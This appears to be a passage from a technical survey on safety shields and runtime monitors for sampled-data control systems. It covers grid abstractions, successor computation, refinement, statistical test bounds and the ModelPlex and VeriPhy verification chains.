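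Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if the number of pending commands is unlimited, even when safety is the only goal and the environment makes no moves. If the number is limited, they can turn the game into an ordinary timed game, which tools such as Uppaal can solve, although the computing time may grow doubly exponentially. A digital controller with a fixed period and bounded latency has such a limit.

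## Building a shield on a finite grid of states

A grid game's guarantee holds only if the game lists every cell the machine could reach. The driving game of Cano Córdoba and colleagues did not list them all. A shield built from the complete list is stricter than necessary, and for some machines the complete list takes far longer to compute than an approximate one.

### From cells to permitted actions

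Brorholt and colleagues solve the safety game on a grid of equal cells. For every cell c and action a, their method records the set N(c, a) of cells the machine may be in one period later if it starts anywhere in c. It first marks every cell that contains an unsafe state as lost. It then repeatedly marks as lost every cell in which each action may lead to a lost cell. In each remaining cell, the shield permits the actions that cannot lead to a lost cell. While the machine runs, the shield only needs to find the current state's cell and look up the permitted actions.

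The proof of soundness is by induction on the readings. Suppose the current state lies in a remaining cell c and the agent takes a permitted action a. At the next reading, the machine's cell is in N(c, a), because that set contains every cell the machine could reach. None of those cells is lost, because the shield forbids any action that could lead to a lost cell. The machine is therefore in a remaining cell, which again has at least one permitted action, and the argument repeats.

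An unnecessary cell in N(c, a) can only make the shield stricter, but leaving out a needed cell can make the shield unsafe, because the machine may then enter a lost cell that the algorithm never checked.

### What one bad corner costs

The shield permits or forbids an action for a whole cell, so a permitted action must be safe from every state in the cell. Suppose each cell for the braking car with its half-second period covers 1 metre and 1 m/s. In the cell with distances from 54 to 55 metres and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s, acceleration is unsafe only in the corner near 54 metres and 20 m/s. That corner makes up about 1 per cent of the cell, but the shield has to forbid acceleration in all of it.

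Solving the game on the grid causes a larger loss, because the rounding recurs in every period. Half a second of braking slows the car from 20 to 17.5 m/s, which lies in the cell from 17 to 18. The game records only the cell, so the next turn must be safe even for a speed of 18 m/s. In effect, the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5. The game also rounds each distance to the car's disadvantage. At 20 m/s, the winning region on this grid begins 55 metres from the obstacle instead of 40, and the car may accelerate only if it is at least 67 metres away, instead of 54.35.

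These figures assume that a stationary car has its own cell. Suppose instead that the slowest cell covers all speeds from 0 up to 1 m/s. A car in it at 0.9 m/s rolls 8 centimetres before it stops, which may take it into the next cell towards the obstacle. The stopped car is still in the slowest speed range, so the game must again allow for a speed of 0.9 m/s. In this game the car creeps forward one cell per period and never stops, so the algorithm marks every cell as lost. Each step is possible from some state in the cell, but no real braking car can make all of them in a row.

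The bouncing ball in *Uppaal Coshy* shows the same effect. The ball's shield uses 1,300 cells for speed and 550 for height, and a coarser grid gives a less permissive shield or none at all. Smaller cells make the shield less conservative but enlarge the game.

### Relations between the grid and the machine

The soundness argument depends on how the machine's states relate to the game's cells. The most common relation in this field is alternating simulation. It requires that, for every state x in a cell c and every action a in the game, the machine has an input u for which every possible next state lies in a cell of N(c, a). The machine can then reproduce whatever a strategy achieves in the game.

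*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) shows that this is not enough for a controller that receives only the current cell, because the right input u may depend on the exact state. In one of the paper's examples, two states share a cell, and the input that moves one forward leaves the other where it is. The controller may also have to run the whole game alongside the machine to keep track of its place in the game, and such games can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

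Their feedback refinement relation removes both problems with stricter conditions. If F(x, a) is the set of states the machine may reach from x in one period, then for every x in c and every action a that the game offers in c:

- the machine can carry out a in state x, and
- every cell that contains a state of F(x, a) belongs to N(c, a).

The game and the machine now use the same action, so the controller needs only the current cell and the strategy computed for the game. Reissig and colleagues prove that these conditions are also necessary if every controller for the game is to work on the machine in this way. Brorholt and colleagues' construction meets the conditions, provided N(c, a) is complete. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) uses the same relation for safety games built from several overlapping models.

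A sensor with an error of up to e may report a state near a boundary as belonging to either of two cells. The designer therefore enlarges each cell by e on every side, so that neighbouring cells overlap, and N(c, a) has to include every cell that the sensor might report next.

Treating sensor error as a disturbance to the motion can produce a controller that fails on the real system, as a counterexample from Reissig and colleagues shows. A system has to get from a to d through b or c. Input 1 leads from b to d, and input 0 leads from c to d, but the sensor may confuse b with c. If the model treats this confusion as real movement between b and c, the controller appears to receive the correct state after each move, and the game has a winning strategy. In reality, the system can stay in c forever while the sensor reports b and the controller keeps sending 1.

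### Violations within a period

N(c, a) describes only where the machine is at the end of a period, so the designer has to encode violations during the period separately.

One method is to add a flag to the state that switches on when the machine enters the unsafe set and never switches off. The flag is still on at the next reading, so the game only has to treat every cell with the flag on as lost. In *Uppaal Coshy*, the model of the ball has a location called Stop, which the ball enters when it hits the ground too slowly and cannot leave. The safety property is that the ball never enters Stop. Because a location is a discrete variable, the tool can check a single state to decide whether a whole cell is safe at the start of the game.

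Brorholt and colleagues instead call the ball dead if, at a reading, it is at most 1 centimetre high and no faster than 1 m/s. A ball could meet both conditions between readings and be higher again at the next one. Missing such a moment does little harm, because the player can hit the ball only above 4 metres, so a ball with that little energy is lost anyway. For a robot that must avoid a forbidden strip, however, the flag is essential. Setting it requires a computation that follows the whole path, since a program that looks only at the final state would never switch the flag on.

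A model without a flag can use a margin instead. If the state moves at a speed of at most M, then at any moment in a period of length T it is within MT/2 of its position at the previous or the next reading. Enlarging the game's unsafe set by MT/2 on each side therefore makes it enough to check the state at the readings. For the robot that covers 5 metres per period, the forbidden strip grows from 3 to 8 metres, so the robot can no longer cross it between two readings.

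Liu and Ozay (2016), in *Finite abstractions with robustness margins for temporal logic-based control synthesis*, add robustness margins to the finite game so that its guarantee extends to the continuous motion. The margins can make the safety requirement stricter, enlarge the successor set N(c, a), or both. The same framework covers motion between samples, sensor errors, model errors and delay.

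A designer can account for latency by treating it as a sensor error. If a command takes effect 0.2 seconds after the sensor reading, a car at 20 m/s has moved about 4 metres by then. The game therefore starts each period from a cell enlarged by that distance and by the possible change in speed. This method is simple but conservative, because the car's movement during the delay is largely predictable from the pending command, and the games in the previous section store that command.

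Margins also make it harder to find any shield. Li, Liu and Ozay (2015), in *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation*, observe that most methods bound the machine's motion with one formula for the whole state space. Where the bound is loose, it adds cells to N(c, a) that the machine cannot reach. Combined with margins for sensor and model errors, these extra cells can easily make the game impossible to win. Their method computes a separate bound for each part of the state space, which leaves fewer extra cells.

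If the algorithm finds no winning strategy, the designer does not know whether the loss is unavoidable or due to the grid. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, 2019) proves that an algorithm can settle a version of this question, namely whether a sampled-data strategy exists that still works when a small disturbance perturbs the equations of motion. As with the Almost ASAP test, the requirement to tolerate small errors probably makes the question decidable, whereas the exact-timing problem of Cassez and colleagues is undecidable.

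### Rigorous successors from one simulation per cell

The machine can start from infinitely many states in a cell, so a program cannot try them all. Reissig and colleagues simulate only the centre of the cell and calculate how far the other states can end up from it. Let r be the list of the cell's half-widths, one for each state variable. After a period T, every state that started in the cell lies within

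r′ = e^(LT) r + ∫₀ᵀ e^(Ls) w ds

of the centre's final position, where w is the largest disturbance to each variable. The matrix L bounds how strongly the rate of change of each variable depends on the others. The program draws a box with half-widths r′ around the final position and puts every cell that touches the box into N(c, a). The box may be too large, but it never leaves out a successor.

For the braking car, the half-widths are 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s. Two cars that brake equally hard keep the same difference in speed, and over half a second a difference of 0.5 m/s changes the distance between them by 0.25 metres. The new half-widths are therefore 0.75 metres and 0.5 m/s. (A car that stops during the period needs separate treatment, because its equation of motion changes.)

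The method can be fast. Reissig and colleagues applied it to a vehicle that had to patrol between two places in a maze without hitting the walls. With about 91,000 cells and 49 combinations of speed and steering angle, the program computed 37 million transitions in 2.25 seconds and solved the game in another 0.54. An earlier method took almost four hours on a similar problem with a simpler task, although it ran on an older computer.

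The same example shows how much a tight bound matters. When Reissig and colleagues used a single matrix L for all inputs, the number of transitions rose by only 16 per cent, but the game no longer had a winning strategy. All the added transitions were spurious, so conservatism alone caused the failure.

The other example is the landing of a DC-9 airliner, with errors in the thrust, the angle of attack and all the sensors. The grid had about 9 million cells and 9.4 billion transitions. Computing the transitions took 11 minutes, and solving the game took 26 seconds. In both examples, the requirements apply only at the sampling instants, so a guarantee for the whole path would need an additional margin.

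The formula for r′ requires the rate of change to vary smoothly with the state. A bouncing ball violates this condition because its velocity jumps when it hits the ground. If only part of a cell reaches the ground within the period, the possible final states can form separate groups, and a single box around the centre's final position is no longer a valid bound.

### Simulating a few points per cell

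For such systems, Brorholt and colleagues approximate the complete list by simulation. Their program places n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulates the system from each point for one period and records the cells where the simulations end. With two state variables and n = 4, that is 16 simulations for each cell and action. If the outcome is partly random, the program also tries different random values, or only the worst one if the designer knows it.

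The program records only real transitions, but it can miss some. Suppose an action stretches a cell so that its two ends land in cells 10 and 12. Some state in between lands in cell 11, but simulating only the ends will miss that transition. If cell 11 is lost, the shield may permit an action that leads there.

Brorholt and colleagues compared the method with JuliaReach, a program that computes rigorous bounds on the reachable states. In their test, a player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit a ball, which loses 3 to 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce. They ran each simulation-based shield for a million episodes with an agent that chose actions at random, because a trained agent may have learned to avoid situations where the shield has to act.

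| Cell size | How the program found successors | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 points per dimension | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run |
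| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state lost |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

The grid with cell size 0.01 has 3.6 million cells and two actions, which works out to about 20 milliseconds of JuliaReach time per cell-action pair. For each pair, JuliaReach divides the period into 100 short steps and handles the bounce. With steps twice as long, its bounds were too loose to prove that the initial state was safe, and at cell size 0.02 it could not prove that any safe strategy existed. At cell size 0.01, the two methods produced very similar shields, and the rigorous one was slightly stricter.

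Rigorous methods can be fast. For a maze problem with about 4.5 million combinations of cells and inputs, the program by Reissig and colleagues bounded the successors in seconds. The ball's flight follows simple equations, so the bounce and the general-purpose software probably account for much of the 41 hours.

In another experiment, Brorholt and colleagues measured how many transitions the simulations miss. They drew 100 million random states, simulated one random action from each and checked whether the program had listed the resulting cell. With three points per dimension and cells at most 1 unit wide, it had in more than 99 per cent of cases. But the player makes 1,200 decisions in 120 seconds, so even an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about a dozen unlisted moves per game. Most of them must be harmless, probably because the missed cell usually lies next to listed cells and is equally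 safe.

More points can also reveal that a shield depended on missing transitions. In one example, a boost converter, a circuit that raises the voltage of a direct current, has to turn 10 volts into 15 and stay within half a volt of 15. At cell size 0.05, two points per dimension gave a shield that had no unsafe runs in testing. With three or four points, the algorithm marked the initial state as lost, so it found no shield.

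With cells of 0.02 or 0.01, the algorithm found a shield for every number of points. So a controller can probably keep the converter safe, and the coarse grid likely caused the failure. The two-point shield may also be safe in practice, but it exists only because its list of successors was incomplete, and the soundness proof does not cover it.

### What clean test runs establish

A proof covers every agent and every possible disturbance within the model. A test gives a bound on the probability of failure for the agent and the disturbances in the test. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99 per cent confidence interval excludes the values of p for which this chance is below 0.5 per cent, which leaves

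p ≤ 5.3/n, approximately.

A million episodes without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about five per million, or a safety probability of at least 99.9995 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues give this figure for the converter, the cruise control and an oil pump. For the ball they give 99.9999 per cent, which is higher than a million episodes can support. If an episode lasts 120 seconds, five failures per million episodes is one failure in about nine months of continuous play.

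The bound also applies only to similar conditions of use. A random agent may rarely reach states with a gap in their list of successors, while a trained agent might find that such a state brings a high reward and return to it often. An adversary could also seek out these states.

*Uppaal Coshy* gives the same kind of guarantee. Its soundness theorem assumes the exact list of successors, but the tool approximates that list by simulation, so the theorem does not cover the tool's shields. For the ball, a trained agent completed 10,000 games of 120 seconds under the shield without failure. With 99 per cent confidence, the probability of failure per game is at most 0.00053, which still allows about one failure every two and a half days of play. This evidence is weaker than that of the 2023 experiments, because there were one hundredth as many runs and the agent had trained under the shield.

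The tool also treats randomness less thoroughly than the earlier program. Its simulator draws random values from the model's own probability distribution instead of trying them systematically, and the user decides how often to repeat each simulation. This works for almost any model, but it can miss rare outcomes. The tool can handle jitter in the same way. In one version of the ball model, the time between decisions varies at random between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, and each simulation runs until the next decision. If no simulation from a cell draws a time close to 0.1 seconds, the shield may not account for gaps that long.

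Soundness also depends on the range of each variable that the grid covers and on how the user treats states outside it. By default, the tool reports an error if the machine leaves the grid. If the user declares that leaving the grid is safe, the shield for the ball becomes more permissive, but the game does not prove that it is safe outside the grid. Reissig and colleagues define no actions outside the bounded cells, so a shield built on their game has to keep the machine within them.

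The user may also leave variables out of the grid to save computation. The tool then gives each omitted variable its initial value in every simulation. The clock that times the player's decisions can be omitted safely because it is always zero when the player chooses. But the shield may be unsafe if an omitted variable affects the motion and can change between decisions.

In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) build a shield for a machine whose equations of motion are unknown. They use recorded data to learn a model that predicts the next state, along with a bound on the model's error. For every cell and action, they then compute lower and upper limits on the probability of reaching each other cell. These limits account for the size of the cells, the random noise and the error of the learned model. The shield keeps only strategies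 whose probability of ever violating the safety requirement stays below a chosen threshold, even for the worst probabilities within the limits.

This guarantee, unlike a bound from test runs, covers every strategy the shield permits, including untested ones. It requires the designer to assume a known limit on how irregular the unknown motion can be, as well as bounded noise. Unbounded noise would eventually push the machine out of any limited region, whatever the shield did. The model describes one step at a time, so the guarantee again applies only at the readings, and the motion between them needs a flag or a margin.

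## Refining the grid and matching it to the sampling period

A grid shield becomes more permissive as its cells shrink, but how small they have to be depends on the sampling period.

### What splitting recovers

The braking car's cell from 54 to 55 metres and 19 to 20 m/s has an unsafe corner near 54 metres and 20 m/s, so the shield had to forbid acceleration throughout the cell. Halving both sides gives four smaller cells, and the exact braking rule permits acceleration everywhere in three of them. The shield then has to forbid it only in the quarter with the unsafe corner. Smaller cells also reduce the rounding in later periods, which returns some lost cells to the winning region.

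At a fixed sampling period, splitting every cell never makes the shield stricter, as long as the successor bounds for each part are no looser than those for the whole cell. Each part can then keep every action the whole cell permitted. But halving the cell width doubles the number of cells along every dimension, so the total grows by a factor of 4 with two state variables, 64 with six and 4,096 with twelve.

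### How a shorter period can empty the shield

Suppose the car can brake at only 2 m/s². The grid has speed cells 1 m/s wide, distance cells 1 m wide and a separate cell for a stopped car. Braking for one period of 0.5 seconds reduces the speed by exactly 1 m/s. Every speed between 19 and 20 m/s therefore moves into the cell from 18 to 19 m/s, so the car in the game slows down as fast as the real one.

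With a period of 0.1 seconds, braking reduces the speed by only 0.2 m/s. A car at 19.9 m/s slows to 19.7 m/s, which is in the same cell. The game records only the cell, so its adversary can choose this outcome again in every later period. In the game the car never slows down, however long it brakes, and the algorithm marks every cell with a moving car as lost.

This loss comes entirely from conservatism, because a controller that runs every 0.1 seconds can do anything that one with a half-second period can do, by holding each command for five periods. Speed cells 0.2 m/s wide restore the shield, because each period of braking again slows the car by exactly one cell.

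In general, if the brakes slow the car at rate B, the period is T and the speed cells have width g, the car in the game brakes at

(g/T) · ⌊BT/g⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Rounding can cost almost one cell per period, or g/T per second, so its effect grows as the period shrinks.

The game also rounds distance in every period. The real car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the table gives the distance it needs in the game.

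| Period | Speed cells | Distance cells | Relative number of cells | Stopping distance in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 m/s | 1 m | 1 | 110 m |
| 0.5 s | 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 4 | 100 m |
| 0.1 s | 1 m/s | 1 m | 1 | never stops |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 m/s | 1 m | 5 | 150 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m | 25 | 110 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.01 m | 500 | 100 m |

Two of these grids give the exact stopping distance because their cell edges line up with the distance the car covers in each period. Keeping this alignment when the period is five times shorter requires distance cells 25 times narrower and 125 times as many cells in total. Few systems line up with a grid this well, since different commands and disturbances change the state by different amounts.

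### Splitting only the undecided cells

Most cells far from the boundary of the winning region are clearly safe or clearly lost, so splitting them wastes computation. Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, split only the cells that a test leaves undecided. Their method applies to discrete-time systems that switch between a few modes, such as a power converter. It starts with one large box that covers the safe set. For each mode, interval arithmetic gives a box that contains every possible next state, and the algorithm then does one of three things:

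- It keeps the box if some mode takes all of it into the current set.
- It discards the box if every mode takes all of it outside the current set.
- Otherwise it halves the box along its longest side and tests both halves, unless the box is already narrower than a limit ε.

After each pass, the algorithm drops the boxes still undecided and repeats the test on the smaller set until nothing changes. The controller can keep the system in the remaining inner set forever, at least at the time steps. If the algorithm keeps the undecided boxes instead, it produces an outer set that contains the whole winning region, like the one Kaynama and colleagues compute. In a test on a nonlinear system without control inputs, the inner set covered 94.9 per cent of the outer set's area with ε = 0.03, and 97.9 per cent with ε = 0.004.

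In the worst case the algorithm splits every box down to the limit, and the number of boxes again grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Several grids with different periods

If cells of different sizes share one short period, the large ones may map partly into themselves, like the speed cells in the car example. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses several grids, called layers, and doubles the period whenever the cell width doubles. This keeps the ratio of cell width to period constant, as it is for the two grids in the table above with a stopping distance of 110 metres.

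The algorithm works in rounds, each starting with the largest cells. It keeps the cells from which some input leads into the current safe set after one long period, and retries the others on the next finer grid with a shorter period. It permanently removes the parts that fail even on the finest grid, and the next round treats them as unsafe. The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing.

An earlier version solved the game on one grid before moving to the next. A large cell then counted as safe only if the controller could keep the system within large cells forever. In the new version, a large cell also counts as safe if the controller can steer the system from it into a group of small cells already found safe on a finer grid. In an example where a system circles among obstacles, this change let the largest cells cover almost the whole region and halved the computing time.

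The algorithm also saves time by computing successors on a fine grid only where the coarser grids have failed. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018), by the same team, measures this saving for a wheeled robot that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. A single fine grid took 3,408 seconds, three layers computed in full took 2,701, and three layers computed only where needed took 609. The advantage shrank as the team added obstacles. With 20 obstacles, the algorithm explored the whole finest grid and took slightly longer than computing every layer in full.

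For pure safety tasks, Hsu and colleagues prove that the layers together keep every state that the finest grid alone would keep. In a six-layer test on a boost converter, the two coarsest layers covered most of the safe set. Using more than seven layers brought no benefit, because the coarsest cells were too large to contribute any states to the safe set.

With a shield built this way, the agent must hold its action for longer in large cells, up to 32 times the shortest period with six layers. The guarantee also applies only at the ends of these periods. A margin to cover the motion in between would have to be 32 times as large in the coarsest layer as in the finest. Hsu and colleagues assume that the system cannot jump over unsafe cells between readings, but their paper omits the exact conditions for this.

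### When refinement is certain to succeed

If the algorithm finds no shield, the designer has to decide whether to keep refining. Li and Liu prove that refinement succeeds if the controller has some margin for error. They call a set r-robust if, from every state in it, some mode takes the system to a state at least r inside the set. Let ρ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If

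ρε ≤ r,

the result of their algorithm contains every r-robust set, so an empty result proves that none exists. If a set with any positive margin exists, a designer who keeps halving ε will therefore find a shield after finitely many attempts, without knowing the margin in advance.

If the margin is zero, the attempts may never end. Li and Liu give the example of a system that rotates every state about the origin by a fixed angle. A state inside a circle centred on the origin stays inside it forever, but states on the circle never move inwards, so there is no margin and their algorithm returns an empty set. A designer who keeps getting empty results therefore can't tell whether the margin is zero or just too small for the method to detect yet.

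The braking car has no margin either. It cannot reverse, so a disturbance that pushed it forward a millimetre every period would eventually push it into the obstacle. The grid still yields a shield, because without such a disturbance a stopped car stays in its cell. A positive margin guarantees that refinement succeeds, but refinement can also succeed without one.

Liu extends the guarantee to continuous motion with held inputs. He compares the system with a copy under a slightly larger disturbance. If the cells and time steps are small enough, every winning strategy in the finite game works on the original system, and the game has a winning strategy whenever the copy has one. Liu calls this property robust completeness.

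In Liu's proof, as in the car example, a shorter period requires smaller cells. With cells of width g and time steps of length T, rounding acts like an extra disturbance of up to about 2g/T. The cells therefore have to shrink faster than the time step, and Liu chooses g = T². The distance cells that gave the exact stopping distance in the table follow the same rule, with widths of 0.25 metres for a period of 0.5 seconds and 0.01 metres for 0.1 seconds.

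The controller's sampling period can be longer than these time steps. Liu divides the period into short steps for the game but lets the input change only at the end of the full period. The short steps and a safety margin together make the guarantee cover the whole path between readings.

Liu's condition can require an enormous number of cells. For a car model with two position variables and a heading, the condition for settling the question at a disturbance of size 0.1 requires a time step of about 0.02 and cells about 0.0004 wide, which gives roughly ten trillion cells. (The paper gives a time step of 0.2, which does not satisfy its own condition.) Liu acknowledges that the bounds are conservative, and tighter successor bounds could replace them. The theorem shows that refinement can succeed, but its formula is impractical for choosing a grid.

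The procedure works for any given sampling period, and also for all periods above a chosen minimum at once. Liu leaves open whether an algorithm can decide whether a suitable period exists.

*Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) proves a related result, robust completeness for discrete-time systems. *Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications* (2018) uses adaptive splitting to achieve robust completeness for systems that must reach a region and stay there. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) extends robust completeness to systems with random dynamics.

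### Coordinates that follow the motion

Sometimes the problem is the shape of the cells rather than their size. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes a point that circles the origin around a disc-shaped obstacle. Every circle outside the disc is safe without any action from the controller. But on a grid of squares 1 unit wide with a period of 1.2, every cell contains a state that moves into a lost cell, so the algorithm marks the whole grid as lost.

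No grid of squares can work if its list of successors is complete, although Brorholt and colleagues suggest that a finer grid might. Rotation preserves area, so it would have to map the boundary between winning and lost cells exactly onto itself. This is impossible for a boundary with finitely many corners, because repeated turns of 1.2 radians never bring a corner back to its starting point.

The solution is to build the grid in polar coordinates, which describe the point by its angle and its distance from the origin. The distance never changes, so a cell leads only to other cells at the same distance, and a coarse grid is enough.

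The method needs one function that converts states to the new coordinates and another that converts them back. To find a cell's successors, the program converts the cell to the original coordinates, applies the motion for one period and converts the result back. While the machine runs, the shield converts the current state to the new coordinates and looks up its cell. The agent can keep using the original coordinates. As in the earlier work, the soundness proof requires a complete successor list, which simulation does not guarantee, and covers only the moments when the state is read.

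They tested the method on three systems:

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

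The satellite moves like the circling point but can also steer inwards or outwards. This gives it some margin, so a fine square grid does produce a shield, but that shield marks a large area around the central obstacle as lost. The polar grid avoids this. In a task of collecting rewards at random places, an agent trained in the original coordinates scored 1.50 under the polar shield and 0.79 under the square one.

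For the ball, the useful quantity is its mechanical energy, which stays constant in flight. The player can hit the ball only above 4 metres, so the grid also needs the velocity, which together with energy determines the height. Using energy and height instead fails because they do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and the algorithm then marks every cell as lost.

Brorholt and colleagues knew of no such constant for the pole, which the controller has to balance by pushing the cart left or right. They first ran the algorithm for only three rounds on a grid of 20 by 20 cells in the original coordinates. The result guaranteed safety for three steps at most, but it showed roughly where the shield would start to forbid each push. They fitted a cubic curve midway between these two boundaries and replaced the angular velocity with its distance from the curve. A grid of 400 cells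 gave a complete shield in the new coordinates but none in the original ones.

The cell counts allow only a rough comparison. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grids so that the resulting shields looked similar, and neither shield in a pair permits everything the other does. The gain also depends on finding suitable coordinates, and the team has not yet generalized its procedure for the pole.

### Compressing a fine shield

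Where a fine grid is unavoidable, neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so the finished shield takes much less memory if it stores them together. *Uppaal Coshy* includes an algorithm for this called CAAP, short for "Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings". It starts with every cell as its own region and tries to extend one region at a time in each direction. An extension has to satisfy three rules:

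- All cells in the larger region permit exactly the same actions.
- The region does not overlap one that the algorithm has already finished.
- What remains of any region it cuts into is still a single rectangular block.

When a region cannot grow further, the algorithm moves on to the next. A second program turns the regions into a decision tree that branches on conditions such as whether the speed is below a certain value. The shield checks a few of these conditions to find the permitted actions.

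The compressed shield permits the same actions as the original in every state, so compression cannot make an unsound shield sound. The compressed shield may not have the fewest possible regions, because the algorithm chooses directions at random and never reconsiders a finished region. Running the algorithm again on its own output usually reduces the number a little more.

| Model | Cells | Regions | Time to build the shield | Time to compress it |
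|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

The reduction for the ball looks larger than it is, because half of its cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and the shield marks all of these as unsafe. CAAP also doesn't reduce the time needed to build the shield, since the tool has to solve the game on the full grid first.

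Changing the coordinates reduces both. When *Uppaal Coshy* used energy and velocity as the ball's coordinates, the tool built a shield with 1,300 cells in 5 seconds, and CAAP compressed it to 79 regions.

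## Running the shield on real hardware

A shield, whether it is a lookup table or a proved formula, runs as a program on a particular machine. That program can behave differently from the strategy in the proof if the sensors report a slightly wrong state, the processor rounds numbers, a control cycle takes too long, or the machine moves in a way the model does not describe.

Refinement proofs can relate a program to a more abstract model, but nobody can prove that a physical car refines its model, because nobody has an exact description of the car. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore compares the machine with its model while the machine runs. It turns a proved model into conditions, called monitors, that a computer evaluates in every control cycle.

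### Checking the action and checking the world

The controller monitor checks the chosen action before it reaches the actuators. For the car driving towards an obstacle, the monitor accepts full braking at any time and acceleration only if the corrected braking rule holds. If the check fails, full braking replaces the command as the fallback action.

The model monitor checks whether the world behaved as modelled. Suppose the car was at distance d and speed v at one reading, held the command a, and is at d⁺ and v⁺ when the next reading comes t⁺ seconds later. For a car that has not stopped in between, the monitor requires

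v⁺ = v + at⁺, d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − at⁺²/2, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The last condition makes the longest permitted gap between runs part of the check.

A theorem prover derives both monitors from the model. It starts with a diamond formula, which is true if at least one run of the model leads from the old reading to the new one. The prover simplifies this formula in advance, and the remaining conditions on the readings form the monitor. If every pair of consecutive readings passes, the whole sequence is consistent with the model, so the safety proof applies to it.

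A simpler monitor that checked only whether the car had hit the obstacle would raise the alarm too late. A monitor that checked only whether the car was still in the winning region would also be too late, because the proof no longer covers any action once the car has left that region.

Mitsch and Platzer automatically generated controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit control and a ground robot. This took between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds, and the largest monitor had 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, few enough to evaluate in every cycle.

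Real readings almost never satisfy exact equations, so a usable model has to include the expected errors. In the water-tank example, a controller sets the inflow f so that the level x stays below a maximum m until the next run. The ideal rule is f ≤ (m − x)/ε. With a level sensor that may be wrong by u, a pump that may deliver up to k times the commanded flow, and a clock that may run slow by a fraction c, the rule becomes

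f ≤ (m − x − u)(1 − c)/(kε),

where x is now the measured level. If there is room for one litre and ε is 2 seconds, the ideal rule allows 0.5 litres per second. A sensor error of 0.1 litres, 10 per cent extra flow and a clock that is 1 per cent slow reduce this to about 0.41. The model monitor then accepts any reading that errors within these bounds could explain.

### What remains guaranteed after a deviation

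If an unsafe command fails the controller monitor's check, the guarantee still holds because the command never reaches the machine. If the model monitor's check fails, however, the machine has already done something the model excludes and may already be unsafe.

Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor for this case. Before each command takes effect, it checks that the machine would stay in the proved region until the next run even if its motion deviated from the model by up to a fixed bound. If that check passed and the deviation stayed within the bound, the machine is still in the region when the model monitor raises the alarm, so the fallback starts from a state the proof covers. The fallback must also work despite whatever caused the deviation. For example, if full braking is safe only when the brakes can slow the car at 5 metres per second squared, a car whose brakes have lost half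 their force is not safe even if it starts braking in time.

Safety is guaranteed only if the machine's deviation is bounded. The monitors compare readings, and a machine that may deviate by any amount could become unsafe and recover between two readings. Without a bound, the fallback is only the best available attempt to limit the damage.

A simulation of the water tank, with a controller that ran every 2 seconds, shows how the checks differ. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow, which the controller monitor blocked at once. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unmodelled inflow raised the level by an extra 0.1, a tenth of the maximum. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was safe. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. Draining the tank then prevented an overflow because the disturbance was small.

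The prediction monitor was also the hardest to produce. Mitsch and Platzer derived one only for the water tank, and did 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

Frequent alarms from the model monitor suggest that the model is wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a model that assumes a ball loses no speed when it bounces. The safety proof is correct, but a real ball violates the monitors.

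### From the model to machine code

These monitors are formulas about real numbers, which a processor can't store exactly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of proofs that leads from the formulas to machine code:

1. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves the model safe.
2. ModelPlex generates a sandbox, a program that runs an untrusted controller together with the two monitors and a fallback. KeYmaera X proves that the sandbox is safe as long as the check on the physics passes.
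3. A separate program, itself proved correct in the prover Isabelle/HOL, rechecks the KeYmaera X proof. Isabelle/HOL also verifies the switch from real numbers to machine arithmetic.
4. A verified compiler, CakeML, translates the sandbox into code for ARM or x64 processors.

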